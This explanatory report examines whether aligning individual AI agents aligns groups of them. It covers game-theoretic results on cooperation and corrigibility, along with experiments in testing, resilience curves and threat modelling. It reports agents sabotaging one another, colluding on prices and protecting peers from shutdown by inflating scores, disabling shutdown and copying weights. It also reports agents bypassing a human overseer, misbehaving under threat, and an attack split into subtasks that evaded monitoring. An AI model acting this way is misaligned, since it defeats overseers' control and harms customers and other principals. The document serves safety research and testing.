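Suppose two companies share a data connection, and each has an agent that backs up its files every night. Each agent can limit its backup speed or take as much of the connection as it can get. The table gives the value of each outcome to the two companies, with Company A's value first.

| | B's agent limits its speed | B's agent takes all it can |
|---|---|---|
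| A's agent limits its speed | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A's agent takes all it can | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A's agent earns its company more by taking all it can, whether B's agent limits its speed (4 instead of 3) or also takes all it can (1 instead of 0). B's agent faces the same choice, so both take all they can and each company gets 1. If both agents had carelessly left a speed limit on, each company would have earned 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

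Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) prove in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* that principals' losses can be arbitrarily large even when each agent wants exactly what its principal wants and pursues it perfectly, because the only Nash equilibrium can be far worse for the principals than the best available outcome. They distinguish control, which is between an agent and its principal, from cooperation, which is among the agents. Either can fail because of what the agents want or what they can do.

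| | Failure of alignment | Failure of capability |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The agent wants something its principal doesn't. | The agent can't work out what would serve its principal. |
| Cooperation | The agents' aims conflict. | The agents can't plan or communicate well enough to work together. |

The row for control matches the misaligned and incompetent participants in the committee's threat model. A company can look for both by examining members one at a time, but this won't reveal failures of cooperation, because those depend on how the members interact.

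Giving every agent the same goal removes the conflict of aims, but the agents can still fail to coordinate, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) calls miscoordination. For example, two agents might both want at least one of two servers to stay online, yet each might restart its own server at the same moment because it expects the other to wait.

### Acceptable by what standard?

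Both companies in the backup example prefer 3 each to 1 each, so nobody has to decide whose interests matter more. But principals often disagree about which outcome is better, and then calling the group aligned has no definite meaning until someone states a standard.

An example from Sourbut and colleagues shows why aligning each agent may not align the group. Two self-driving cars can each take a motorway, worth 6 to the passenger, or a coast road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers the motorway's value by 3 or the coast road's by 2. If each car values the roads as its passenger does, it does best on the motorway whatever the other car does, so both take it and each passenger gets 3. If one car took the coast road instead, the passengers would get 6 and 2, for a total of 8 rather than 6.

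If the cars split up, the average rises from 3 to 4, but the worse-off passenger gets 2 instead of 3. Sourbut and colleagues judge outcomes by the average, so by their measure two cars on the motorway is a failure. Having both cars there would be the right result if outcomes were judged by how the worse-off passenger fares.

Hammond and colleagues list several standards for an agent that serves many people, including prioritizing the worst off and seeking terms everyone could accept. Some researchers reject adding up preferences at all. A developer may also apply a standard without choosing it, because the usual way of training a model on many people's preferences corresponds to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points based on its place in each voter's ranking.

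Agents can serve all their principals well at a third party's expense. Anthropic put groups of three to eight agents in a pricing game in which sellers with the same wholesale cost compete for buyers. In the textbook version, sellers undercut one another until the price is close to cost. Each agent's goal was to maximise its own profit. When the agents could talk privately, they began to collude almost at once. One argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

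When Anthropic removed every direct channel between the agents, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list of offers. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but the evidence is weaker, since competing sellers with equal costs would also end up charging the same price. Distinguishing collusion from competition requires knowing how far the price stayed above cost, which Anthropic does not state.

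The backup agents harmed their principals by failing to cooperate, so training agents to cooperate more readily would help in that case. The same training could make the sellers' case worse, because the sellers' agents harmed customers by cooperating.

### The argument that safety does not compose

A property composes if a group has it whenever all its members do. Anderson and Hammond et al. argue that many safety properties do not compose.

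1. Alignment, in its most common technical sense, is a relation between one agent and its principal. It includes no promise about other principals or about outsiders.
2. What a group does depends on how its members' actions combine. Several agents can each carry out a harmless-looking step of a cyberattack, and errors that are tolerable in one agent can build up when agents react to one another.
3. A group can therefore lack a property that all its members have, such as accepting correction, and can have one that no member has, such as a dangerous capability.
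4. Developers mostly test and monitor agents one at a time, so they can miss both.

Anderson's clearest evidence is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group, GTG-1002, had Claude break the work into subtasks that looked harmless, which other Claude agents carried out. Anthropic's monitoring did not recognise the subtasks as parts of an attack. The campaign supports the second and third steps, but its human operators were hostile, so it provides little evidence about agents whose principals mean well.

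The third step is only that a group *can* differ from its members, which one example is enough to prove. Anderson makes the stronger claim that safety *often* fails to compose. Supporting that claim would require a count of how many real groups do worse than their members, and neither source provides one. Hammond and colleagues also acknowledge that loyal agents can do little to improve the outcome if their principals are bitterly opposed. They add that real conflicts are seldom that stark, and that well-meaning people are often drawn into conflict.

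### Agents that accept correction until they meet

The most precise result concerns corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people oversee it, modify it and switch it off. Researchers study it with the off-switch game, in which an agent can act, wait for a person's decision, or switch itself off. If the person never errs, an agent that is unsure whether its action is good loses nothing by waiting, because the person will approve the action if it is good and block it if it is bad.

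Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, allow for people who make mistakes. The person approves an action of value u with probability

e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1),

where a larger β means more mistakes. Suppose the agent's belief about u follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The agent then prefers to wait, or is indifferent, exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β.

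An agent waits more readily when it is uncertain and less readily when it expects the person to err. With σ = 1 and β = 1, it waits if the value it expects lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

Agrawal and colleagues call an agent individually corrigible if it values waiting at least as much as its other options when all other agents are off. They call a group corrigible if everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium and, in every pure-strategy equilibrium, each agent values waiting at least as much as acting or switching off.

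An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues has the simplest example. Two nations each have an AI system that can act at once on a threat to undersea cables or wait for its government. The table shows one system's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| This system's choice | The other acts | The other waits | The other is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 3 | 4 | 4 |
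| Wait | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each system is individually corrigible, because when the other is off, waiting earns 5 and acting earns 4. Waiting is still best if the other waits, but if the other acts, acting earns 3 and waiting only 2. The game has two equilibria: both wait and get 6 each, or both act and get 3 each. The second makes the group incorrigible by definition. Systems that trusted each other could still choose the first, so the second outcome is possible but not certain.

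In the published version's main example, only the bad equilibrium remains. Two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager can stop either. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with σ = 1 and β = 1. If both campaigns run, the company gets 40% of the first's value plus 60% of the second's. When the other agent is off, each agent gets 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so both are individually corrigible.

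Now suppose the second agent launches without asking. If the first agent waits, the manager may decide to run only the second campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. The first agent expects −0.18 from waiting and −0.10 from launching, so it launches. The second agent also prefers to launch if the first does. When both bypass the manager, the first expects −0.10 and the second 0.10, compared with 0.39 and 0.40 if both had waited.

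These two agents were barely corrigible to begin with, since 0.48 is close to the limit of 0.5. Agrawal and colleagues say they found the same failure widely across many other ways of combining two actions, but they leave those results to a longer version of the paper. They also prove that any number of corrigible agents are corrigible as a group when the values of their actions add up. Even a small departure from that sum can change the result. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own action waits when it is alone. If two actions together are worth 0.15 more than their sum, the same agent's action adds an expected 0.55 when the other agent acts, so it stops waiting.

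The proofs assume that the agents choose at the same time, cannot communicate, and know each other's fixed beliefs. Most of the analysis covers two agents with one human overseer, and none of it involves language models. The analysis also assumes that an agent can override the off switch, which a company can prevent by withholding server passwords from the committee's members.

### Three agents with incompatible tasks

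Anthropic tested what language-model agents do when their instructions conflict. It asked three copies of one model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language, and did not tell them about one another. Over four hours, copies of every model tested came to assume the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed the others' programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's.

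Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and sorted them by how the conflict ended. An episode ended by force if an agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and in a truce if all three agreed to a resolution.

| Model | How the episodes ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most ended by force or never settled. |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most settled, usually within two hours. |
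| Mythos 5 | 98% ended in a truce. |

In some episodes that ended in a truce, a Mythos agent had first locked the others out and later reversed this. Some truces also treated the three tasks unfairly. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test which language ran the program fastest and let the winner take over. In one of these, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the other two accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. Whether those two users would find the outcome acceptable again depends on the standard.

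The agents that planted disguised code were not aligned themselves, since few employers would want an agent to do that when asked to rewrite a program. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate a failure of the group alone. But testing one agent alone would have missed this misconduct, because the agent would have had nobody to sabotage.

### Organisations that serve the client and harm others

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a group of agents that ran on the same model and shared one goal. In ten of the twelve tasks, a consultancy had to write a business proposal. Each of these tasks was based on conduct that a US federal agency had penalised, such as a bank's discriminatory lending. In the other two, a software team had to build a news recommender or a system to decide which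 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

A language model graded the proposals for business value and for ethics, defined as agreement with the published principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude. For the software, the business measures were article views and cost per patient, and the ethics measures were misinformation and missed sepsis cases. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the groups on average scored higher on business and lower on ethics than the single agent.

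Single agents scored 2.92 points higher than groups on the grader's ethics scale of 1 to 7. Single agents also refused more of the consultancy tasks, and a refusal earned a perfect score, but this explains only about a fifth of the difference. When Shen and colleagues left out refusals, single agents still scored 2.27 points higher. Human raters, who were paid members of the public and not ethicists, judged 74 proposals by what would happen if someone carried them out. They also rated the groups' proposals as less ethical, at 0.38 against 0.72 for single agents on a scale from 0 to 1.

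Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages and found two likely causes. One was the division of work. Agents with a broad role in the consultancy raised ethical concerns, while agents asked only for a financial projection or a web search did so without mentioning any. A single agent always saw the whole problem. In the news task, single agents usually combined a language model with fixed rules against dubious articles, but groups almost always left out the rules.

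The other cause was that objections had no effect. In the consultancy, colleagues ignored agents that raised concerns and then stopped emailing them. In one software run, an agent proposed a method that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had built a more balanced method but approved the proposal anyway. Adding a reviewer may therefore make a group look safer than it is.

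Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents that differed in structure, roles and lines of contact, and none of these features had a large effect.

### Agents that protect other agents

Many companies use one agent to assess another. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested how agents behave when an honest assessment would lead to the other agent's shutdown. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that all seven models tested sometimes protected the other agent without being told to. They inflated its scores, disabled the shutdown mechanism, or copied its weights (the numbers that make up a model) to another server.

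*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that in 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of an agent it had worked well with. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly and refused the task. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials when another agent was present and in 1% when it was alone. The paper also reports the same kind of behaviour in an eighth model, Claude Opus 4.5.

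Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team does not know what causes the behaviour. A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, supports the main finding but reports that models protected a human employee facing dismissal about as much as an AI agent facing shutdown. The behaviour may therefore have little to do with the other party being an AI.

### How far better members improve the group

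The evidence that aligning each agent does not align the group comes partly from older models, and newer ones often do better in groups. Mythos 5, for example, reached near-universal truces and succeeded with privately held facts. Shen and colleagues repeated their tests with Claude Opus 4.5, a later model than Opus 4.1. The table shows how much lower groups scored than single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

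| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

With the newer model, the difference between single agents and groups almost disappeared in two of the three settings. In the third, the news task, single agents and groups improved by the same amount, about 0.21, so the difference did not change. GPT models showed no consistent difference between single agents and groups, but this is only partly reassuring because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even as a single agent.

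Training can also make a group worse. In Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses, Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels. According to Anderson, Anthropic traced this behaviour to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents, and it disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8. A single model's training therefore has a large effect on how groups of that model behave. Anderson expects the problem to return as developers train more agents in competition with one another.

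Groups can correct their members as well as corrupt them. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, strong models made weak ones more accurate on mathematics problems. In Anthropic's conflict, some agents removed their malicious code, apologised and asked a human to step in. Replacing agents told to ignore ethics with ordinary ones raised the ethics score in Shen and colleagues' consultancies. But correction takes more than good members. The protesters in DeepMind's swarm and the objectors in the consultancy noticed the problem but had no power to stop it.

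Better individual alignment therefore seems to remove much of the misconduct that agents show in groups, at least in the few settings that researchers have tested. It can't remove the prisoner's dilemma, in which the agents' loyalty to their separate principals produces the loss. An agent that also cared about the other company would limit its speed, but it would risk a result of 0 for its own company if the other agent did not do the same.

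### What the Byzantine model misses when no member is faulty

With no faulty members, f = 0, so the classical bound N > 3f holds for a group of any size. The theory therefore predicts no trouble for the backup agents or the sellers, and it does not account for the customers whom the sellers' minimum price would harm.

It also leads to the wrong remedy. A company that suspects a Byzantine member tries to find and replace it, but replacing either backup agent with an equally loyal one would leave both companies with 1. The companies would do better to change the situation, for instance by having the connection's operator enforce a speed limit on both.

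The committee of seven can fail this way even though it has only one principal. Suppose the company divides up the review of the old database server, so that one member checks its cost, another its backups, a third its security, and the rest other questions. Each member answers its own question correctly and approves. Nobody is assigned to ask who else depends on the server, so the change passes with seven valid votes and the payroll key is lost. These would count as honest errors under He and Yu's limit e, but testing each member on its own question would find no errors. To prevent this, the company has to assign a member to check what the whole change will do, and let that member's objection hold up the vote.

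## How can the alignment of a group be tested?

The company can test an agent alone, among teammates whose messages the testers have written, or in the whole group with some members made faulty on purpose. If it tests each committee member only on that member's own question, it won't discover that nobody checks who else depends on the server.

### From one agent to the whole group

Testing one agent alone takes the least computation, and testers can repeat the same situation exactly. Such tests measure how often the agent makes mistakes and whether it gives in to temptation. But the agent has no other agents to copy, persuade or obstruct, so these tests cannot reveal failures that spread between agents. In tests by Microsoft, for example, agents passed on a malicious message that collected private data at each step and drew in agents that had not been involved.

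Good conduct among copies of the same model may not carry over to a mixed group either. Emergence AI, a startup that builds agent systems for businesses, ran simulated worlds of ten agents each. Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* reports that agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed no recorded violence in a world without other models, but used intimidation and theft in a world they shared with other models. Emergence AI ran only one world of each kind, so chance may explain part of the difference.

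Scripted teammates, like those in Check Point's experiment, let testers vary one influence at a time. This setup can measure how an agent responds when four teammates change their minds, but not whether unscripted teammates would do so, or how they would react once the agent gave in.

Testers have to run the whole group to observe those reactions. One method is fault injection, in which engineers make components faulty on purpose to see how a system copes. Huang and colleagues did this by planting errors in groups of agents. The test includes all interactions between members, such as discussion, imitation and voting. It needs the group's real protocol, tools and access rights, and it covers only the faults that testers thought to plant.

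Human testers can look for unplanned faults. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, persistent file storage and unrestricted control of a computer, and let twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks. Some researchers made ordinary requests, while others impersonated the agents' owners or planted malicious instructions. The researchers found ten security weaknesses and six cases of safe behaviour. A search like this shows which failures are possible, but not how often they would occur in ordinary use.

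### Resilience curves

The company can measure how well the committee copes with faulty members by planting k of them and running the committee many times on requests with known correct answers. The resilience curve R(k) gives the share of runs with an acceptable outcome for each k, starting from 0.

Incompetent and deceptive members need separate curves, because incompetent members make scattered errors that partly cancel out, while deceptive members can all push toward the same outcome. Harmful and sound requests also need separate curves, because a committee that rejects everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones.

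The table shows the curves the committee would have if its members voted without talking to one another. Each honest member misjudges 10% of requests, independently of the others. Each incompetent member approves or rejects at random. Each deceptive member approves every harmful change and withholds its vote on every sound one.

| Planted members (k) | Harmful change blocked, incompetent members | Harmful change blocked, deceptive members | Sound change passed, deceptive members |
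|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 97.4% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 99.1% | 59.0% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 94.8% | 0% |
| 4 | 97.6% | 72.9% | 0% |
| 5 | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |

Two deceptive members hardly weaken the committee's protection against harmful changes, but they block 41% of sound ones, because a sound change then needs approval from all five honest members.

Real members talk before they vote, so the company should compare its measured curve with this calculated one. Under the Friedkin–Johnsen formula, two stubborn members can persuade all five honest ones to approve a harmful change. The measured R(2) would then be close to 0% instead of 99.1%, and the company would know that the discussion caused the drop. A measured curve above the calculated one would mean members correct one another's errors.

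The result can also depend on which members are faulty, since a faulty hub does more damage than a faulty member at the edge. The company should therefore also draw a curve showing, for each k, the lowest success rate among all ways of choosing k faulty members. A committee of seven has 21 possible faulty pairs. Suppose the true success rate is 90% for every pair, and the company runs each pair 20 times. The chance that at least one pair will score 75% or lower is still about 60%. To avoid mistaking bad luck for a weak spot, the company should retest the worst pair with new runs.

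A curve for deceptive members also depends on their tactics. Testers can try several tactics and report the results for the most damaging one, but a real attacker may think of a worse one, so the measured curve probably understates the damage such members can do.

### Telling misalignment from incompetence

Testers know what kind of fault they planted. If an ordinary member misbehaves, they have to infer the kind of fault from its behaviour, and they can start by checking whether its errors favour one outcome.

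Suppose a member makes 20 errors on requests where a mistake could help or hurt a particular contractor, and 18 of the errors help the contractor. If errors in either direction were equally likely, the chance of 18 or more helping would be about 1 in 5,000. The errors are therefore not random, but they could still be honest, like those of a member that always overlooks keys needed only once a quarter.

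The company can separate the two explanations by changing the incentive and keeping the difficulty fixed. It could give the member two versions of each request with the same evidence, but state in one that approval would lead to the member's shutdown. An incompetent member should err about equally often in both. If the member wrongly rejects 10% of sound changes in the neutral version and 40% in the shutdown version, lack of skill can't explain the increase. If its error rate doesn't change, the company has ruled out only the incentive it tested.

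*AM-BENCH* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) used a similar design to test ten models, one agent at a time. It was based on the "fraud triangle", the criminological theory that people commit fraud when they feel pressure, see an opportunity and can justify the act to themselves. For an AI agent, pressure means a threat to something useful for almost any goal, such as staying in operation or keeping access to data.

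Each agent works for a simulated business and has two or three very simple tasks. While doing them, it comes across a threat and an opportunity for misconduct, such as deceiving a manager or evading a safety control. The benchmark combines five kinds of threat with seven industries to make 35 scenarios, and each model was tested 25 times on each. GPT-5 mini judged the responses, and its verdicts agreed substantially with a human expert's on a sample of 105 responses.

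The researchers then removed the threat, the opportunity or both. The table gives the share of responses with misconduct for six of the models.

| Model | Neither | Opportunity only | Threat only | Threat and opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3% | 34.5% | 34.9% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.7% | 35.1% | 14.1% | 54.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 1.3% | 31.2% | 9.5% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.5% | 18.1% | 2.3% | 14.3% |
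| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 2.9% | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

No model misbehaved in more than 1.3% of responses when there was neither a threat nor an opportunity. General clumsiness would have caused misbehavior in that condition too, so it can't explain most of the misbehavior in the other conditions.

For seven of the ten models, removing the opportunity reduced misconduct more than removing the threat did. This is encouraging for companies, because they can restrict an agent's access more easily than they can change what it responds to. But Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in 34.9% of responses even without the planted opportunity. It may have found other ways to misuse its tools, or the judge, which often misclassified neutral phrases as malicious, may have been too strict.

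GPT-5.4 mini misbehaved slightly less often when the opportunity came with a threat. Testers who varied only the threat could have concluded that incentives didn't affect the model and mistaken its misconduct for incompetence.

An agent's written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. Zhang and colleagues checked whether each agent noticed the threat and the opportunity, recognised that exploiting it would be wrong, and explained its choice. Gemini 3 Flash did all four in 30% of responses, so at least 45% of its misconduct occurred without all four. The researchers interpret misconduct with all four as a failure of values. When at least one of the four is missing, the agent may not have understood the situation, or it may have understood more than it wrote down.

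### How many runs are enough?

A test of a group produces many messages and votes but few independent observations. In DeepMind's experiment, 14 of 100 agents cheated. If each agent had decided independently, the true rate of cheating would probably lie between about 9% and 22%. But the agents could copy one another's fake proofs, so the number who cheated might have been zero if no agent had discovered the trick, or much higher if more had noticed it early. An estimate of how often such groups go wrong should therefore count a run of 100 agents as one observation.

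Counting individual acts of misconduct can mislead in the same way. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, made 122 runs with seven models. Scientific American reports that agents took 19 actions outside the permitted scope, all in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Dividing 19 actions by 122 runs gives 16%, but only 8% of the runs included an action outside the permitted scope.

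Even separate runs may not be independent. Anderson notes that Mythos 5 agents in AISI's tests used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs, and used accounts that other agents had created. Testers therefore have to clear shared storage, accounts and memories between runs, and check that nothing remains.

A clean result is weaker evidence than it looks. If a group fails with probability p in each run, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate still compatible with n clean runs, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

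p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large.

| Independent runs without a failure | What the company can claim at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | The failure rate is below 95%. |
| 20 | The failure rate is below 14%. |
| 300 | The failure rate is below 1%. |
| 3,000 | The failure rate is below 0.1%. |

A single run of 100 agents without a failure is therefore very weak evidence about the group's failure rate. With 300 runs, the upper limit on that rate is 1% if none fail and about 1.6% if one fails. Like He and Yu's estimates, these limits apply only to requests similar to those in the test.

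Each point on a resilience curve needs its own set of runs. With 300 runs per point, the company needs 2,100 runs to test zero to three planted members of each kind, and more to try different placements or separate harmful from sound requests. Smaller samples can show a collapse but not a moderate decline. Suppose the committee succeeds in 18 of 20 runs without a planted member and in 14 of 20 with one. Even if the planted member made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance almost one time in four. The company can reduce the noise by using the same requests in both conditions.

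### Finding the member that caused a failure

After a failed run, the company needs to know which member to repair. One way to find out is to replace one member's message in the record of the run with a correct one, then run the group again from that point. If the group usually succeeds, the company has probably found a cause. It has to run each replay several times because language models may respond differently to the same messages.

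Replacing one member at a time can miss the cause. Suppose a harmful change needs five approvals from a group of seven. If exactly five members wrongly approve it, correcting any one of them blocks the change, so all five appear equally responsible. If all seven wrongly approve it, correcting any one leaves six approvals and the change still passes, so no member appears responsible. The company would have to correct three members at once to block it, and any three would do. In that case, it would do better to look for a shared cause, such as a common model or a forged log.

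*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tested whether language models can identify the agent responsible for a failure by reading the record. Its dataset contains failures from 127 multi-agent systems, in which human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive mistake. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for finding the step where the mistake occurred was right 14.2% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a company shouldn't replace an agent on such evidence alone.

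The company can test any attribution method on its own committee by planting a fault and checking whether the method finds it. This works only for failures that have a culprit. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitors miss attacks split into harmless-looking steps when they examine each agent's actions separately. Investigators have to look at the combined actions instead.

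### Eight towns over sixteen days

Some failures appear only after testers would normally have stopped. Emergence AI's second study, Emergence World 2, released in September 2026, ran for 16 days. According to Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), the company built eight identical simulated towns with ten agents each. Seven towns each ran all their agents on a single model, and the eighth mixed models. The agents could use over 120 tools to talk, vote, run code and transfer money. They needed credits to keep their energy up, and could earn them through work or steal them. The simulation permanently deleted any agent that had no energy for 24 hours.

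After leaving the towns alone for the first few days, the researchers staged three attacks through the agents' mailboxes and the public notice board:

- On day 4, messages promised free credits and supplied code for the agents to run. Some of the messages linked to an outside page.
- On day 10, a forged letter from the town hall claimed that human lawmakers were preparing to shut down leading AI projects, including the town.
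- On day 13, a search tool appeared that let agents read one another's private diaries. The researchers openly stated that it came from a break-in.

According to Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway*, no town withstood all three attacks. Some agents recognised the malicious instructions and warned their neighbours, but kept interacting with the instructions. In every town that received false information, some agents acted on it or published it before checking it.

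Some agents had also saved the malicious instructions in their memory. In one case, agents reopened a planted address about 46 hours after the attack. Testers who had checked the town the next day might have concluded that it had recovered. A company can reduce this risk by searching members' memories for planted text after an attack and continuing the test long enough for members to return to old notes.

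The study is much weaker as a comparison of models, because it has only eight towns, with one for each model. Every town that lasted long enough faced the attacks on the same days, so the researchers can't separate the effects of an attack from changes that would have happened anyway. The claim that no town withstood all three attacks can apply to at most seven of the eight towns. The Bulgarian report *Нова притеснителна симулация* notes that the town with only Grok agents ended on day 4, when its agents ran out of energy after failing to cooperate.

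Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the results. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes it as a startup that helps small businesses build AI applications. The company's page on the first study, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, presents it as a demonstration of the company's platform. Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, used the earlier results to argue that autonomous AI needs a separate safety layer based on formal verification. The return to the planted address still matters despite these weaknesses, because one documented case is enough to show that such a delay can happen.

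Testers who rely on reading messages may also understand less of them as a long test goes on. By the end, agents in every town had changed how they wrote. Those running on GPT-5.5 dropped grammar and shortened their messages, while those running on Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote wordy messages full of jargon. Testers can still measure outcomes directly, such as who opened a file or where money went.

### What developers test before release

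When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card describing the model's abilities, risks and test results. Anderson, writing on 26 August 2026, found very few tests of groups in these documents. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 included some basic tests of what groups of agents can do. The only other multi-agent test in any system card was Vending-Bench Arena.

That test can expose misconduct between competing businesses, such as Claude's illegal cartels, but it reveals little about a committee whose members are supposed to cooperate. Anderson concludes that current tests don't measure what groups can do or tend to do. He is a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on such problems, so he has a professional interest in more testing of groups.

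Tests of ability also need to account for computation, since a group may do better than one agent only because it uses more. Anderson cites an Anthropic experiment in which coordinated agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as separate agents that processed the same amount of text. He expects coordination to help more in real attacks, where speed matters and one agent's discovery can guide another's search.

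Even with better system cards, the company would still need its own tests, because a developer can't foresee every group that customers will build or which other models, tools and access rights they will combine.

### When agents know they are in a test

A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in real use. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it weakens tests at every level.

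An agent tested alone may suspect a test if the scenario is too neat. To make this less likely, Zhang and colleagues let agents discover threats and opportunities through their tools, and avoided the urgent deadlines of earlier tests. Scripted teammates are easier to spot if they ignore questions or repeat themselves. When a whole group is tested, a planted saboteur may act implausibly, and one member that recognises the test can tell the others. The group's good behaviour would then reflect that member's suspicion rather than the group's alignment.

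Suppose the committee passes 300 runs without a failure but recognises 270 of them as tests. Only the other 30 provide evidence about how it behaves when it thinks the work is real. By the 3/n rule, the company can claim only that the failure rate is below about 10%, rather than 1%. In practice, the company wouldn't know how many runs the members had recognised, because they may not mention it.

Agents can behave worse when they know they are being tested. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so because they knew a program would grade them. Agents in a simulated town may treat theft as part of a game, especially since the tool for transferring money has a setting for stealing. Testers can therefore overestimate misconduct as well as underestimate it.

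The company can make a test harder to recognise by hiding it in the committee's ordinary work. It could copy an old request, alter one detail so that the requested change would be harmful, and place it in the normal queue. If the committee approves the change, separate software intercepts the approval before it reaches the server. The request has to match the real systems that members can inspect, or a careful member will notice. The members also shouldn't learn afterwards which requests were tests, since they could save that in memory and use it to recognise the next one.

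## What does a complete threat model for a deployed system look like?

Before the company can use its test results to make a claim about the deployed committee, it has to write down the assumptions behind those results. Published security frameworks for listing the threats to a group of agents help the company notice threats it might have forgotten, but it still has to supply most of the numbers itself.

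### What the published frameworks record

The *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), applies OWASP's existing list of AI agent threats to systems in which several agents work together. MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy*, part of an open playbook based on the guide, reproduces the 15 threats on that list. They include rogue agents, deceptive behaviour, impersonation, corrupted messages and false outputs that spread from agent to agent. Another is that people may approve requests without reading them when too many arrive.

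The playbook shares the name MAESTRO with a method that Huang (2025) proposed in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* for finding threats across the whole life of an AI system. MAESTRO has ten phases. The company first records the system's purpose and its own tolerance for risk, then the system's components, likely attackers, valuable data and the boundaries between zones of different trust. After that it lists threats, plans countermeasures, checks the code and records the residual risk, which is the risk the countermeasures leave.

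For the committee, this procedure would probably identify the server passwords and the shared backup log. However, its required inputs don't include a limit on how many agents may fail at once, so a company could complete all ten phases without knowing how many votes a decision needs.

*Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) lists 17 gaps in OWASP's coverage. It rates ten of these threats as missing from the guide and seven as partly covered. One of the seven is the emergent insider threat, in which an agent acts against other agents because their objectives conflict. OWASP's rogue agent, by contrast, is one that somebody planted or took over. In the paper's example, agents attack the agent that checks their work, using messages designed to make it drop its safety rules. Similarly, Anthropic's three agents with incompatible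 programming tasks disabled one another's accounts with no attacker involved.

Several other gaps also apply to the committee.

| Proposed threat | How it could appear in the committee |
|---|---|
| Emergent collusion | Members approve one another's work so that all of them keep a high success rate. |
| Delegation pressure | A coordinator pushes a change through despite a reviewer's objection. |
| Goal drift | "Switch off the server if nobody needs it" becomes "switch off the server" after three agents have passed it on. |
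| Exploits across different agents | An attacker gives each agent a harmless-looking part of a harmful change. |
| Distortion by a security filter | A filter that rewords messages to block secret signals drops the word "quarterly". |

Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt illustrate these threats with scenarios but don't estimate how often they occur. The list is therefore useful for deciding what to test, but not for setting a value for f.

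Chu's scheme describes attackers by their position, knowledge, goal and persistence, and divides knowledge into three levels. A black-box attacker sees only the system's inputs and outputs, a grey-box attacker also knows its design, and a white-box attacker has full access, including to the models' weights. The company might plan for an outsider who can plant text, knows the voting rules but not the weights, wants a harmful change approved, and keeps trying for months.

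A misaligned member fits this scheme awkwardly, because the scheme has no position for a fellow agent. A separate list of six actors that may be untrustworthy does include fellow agents, along with developers, operators, users, suppliers and the environment. The company should therefore describe its attackers and its faulty members in separate entries.

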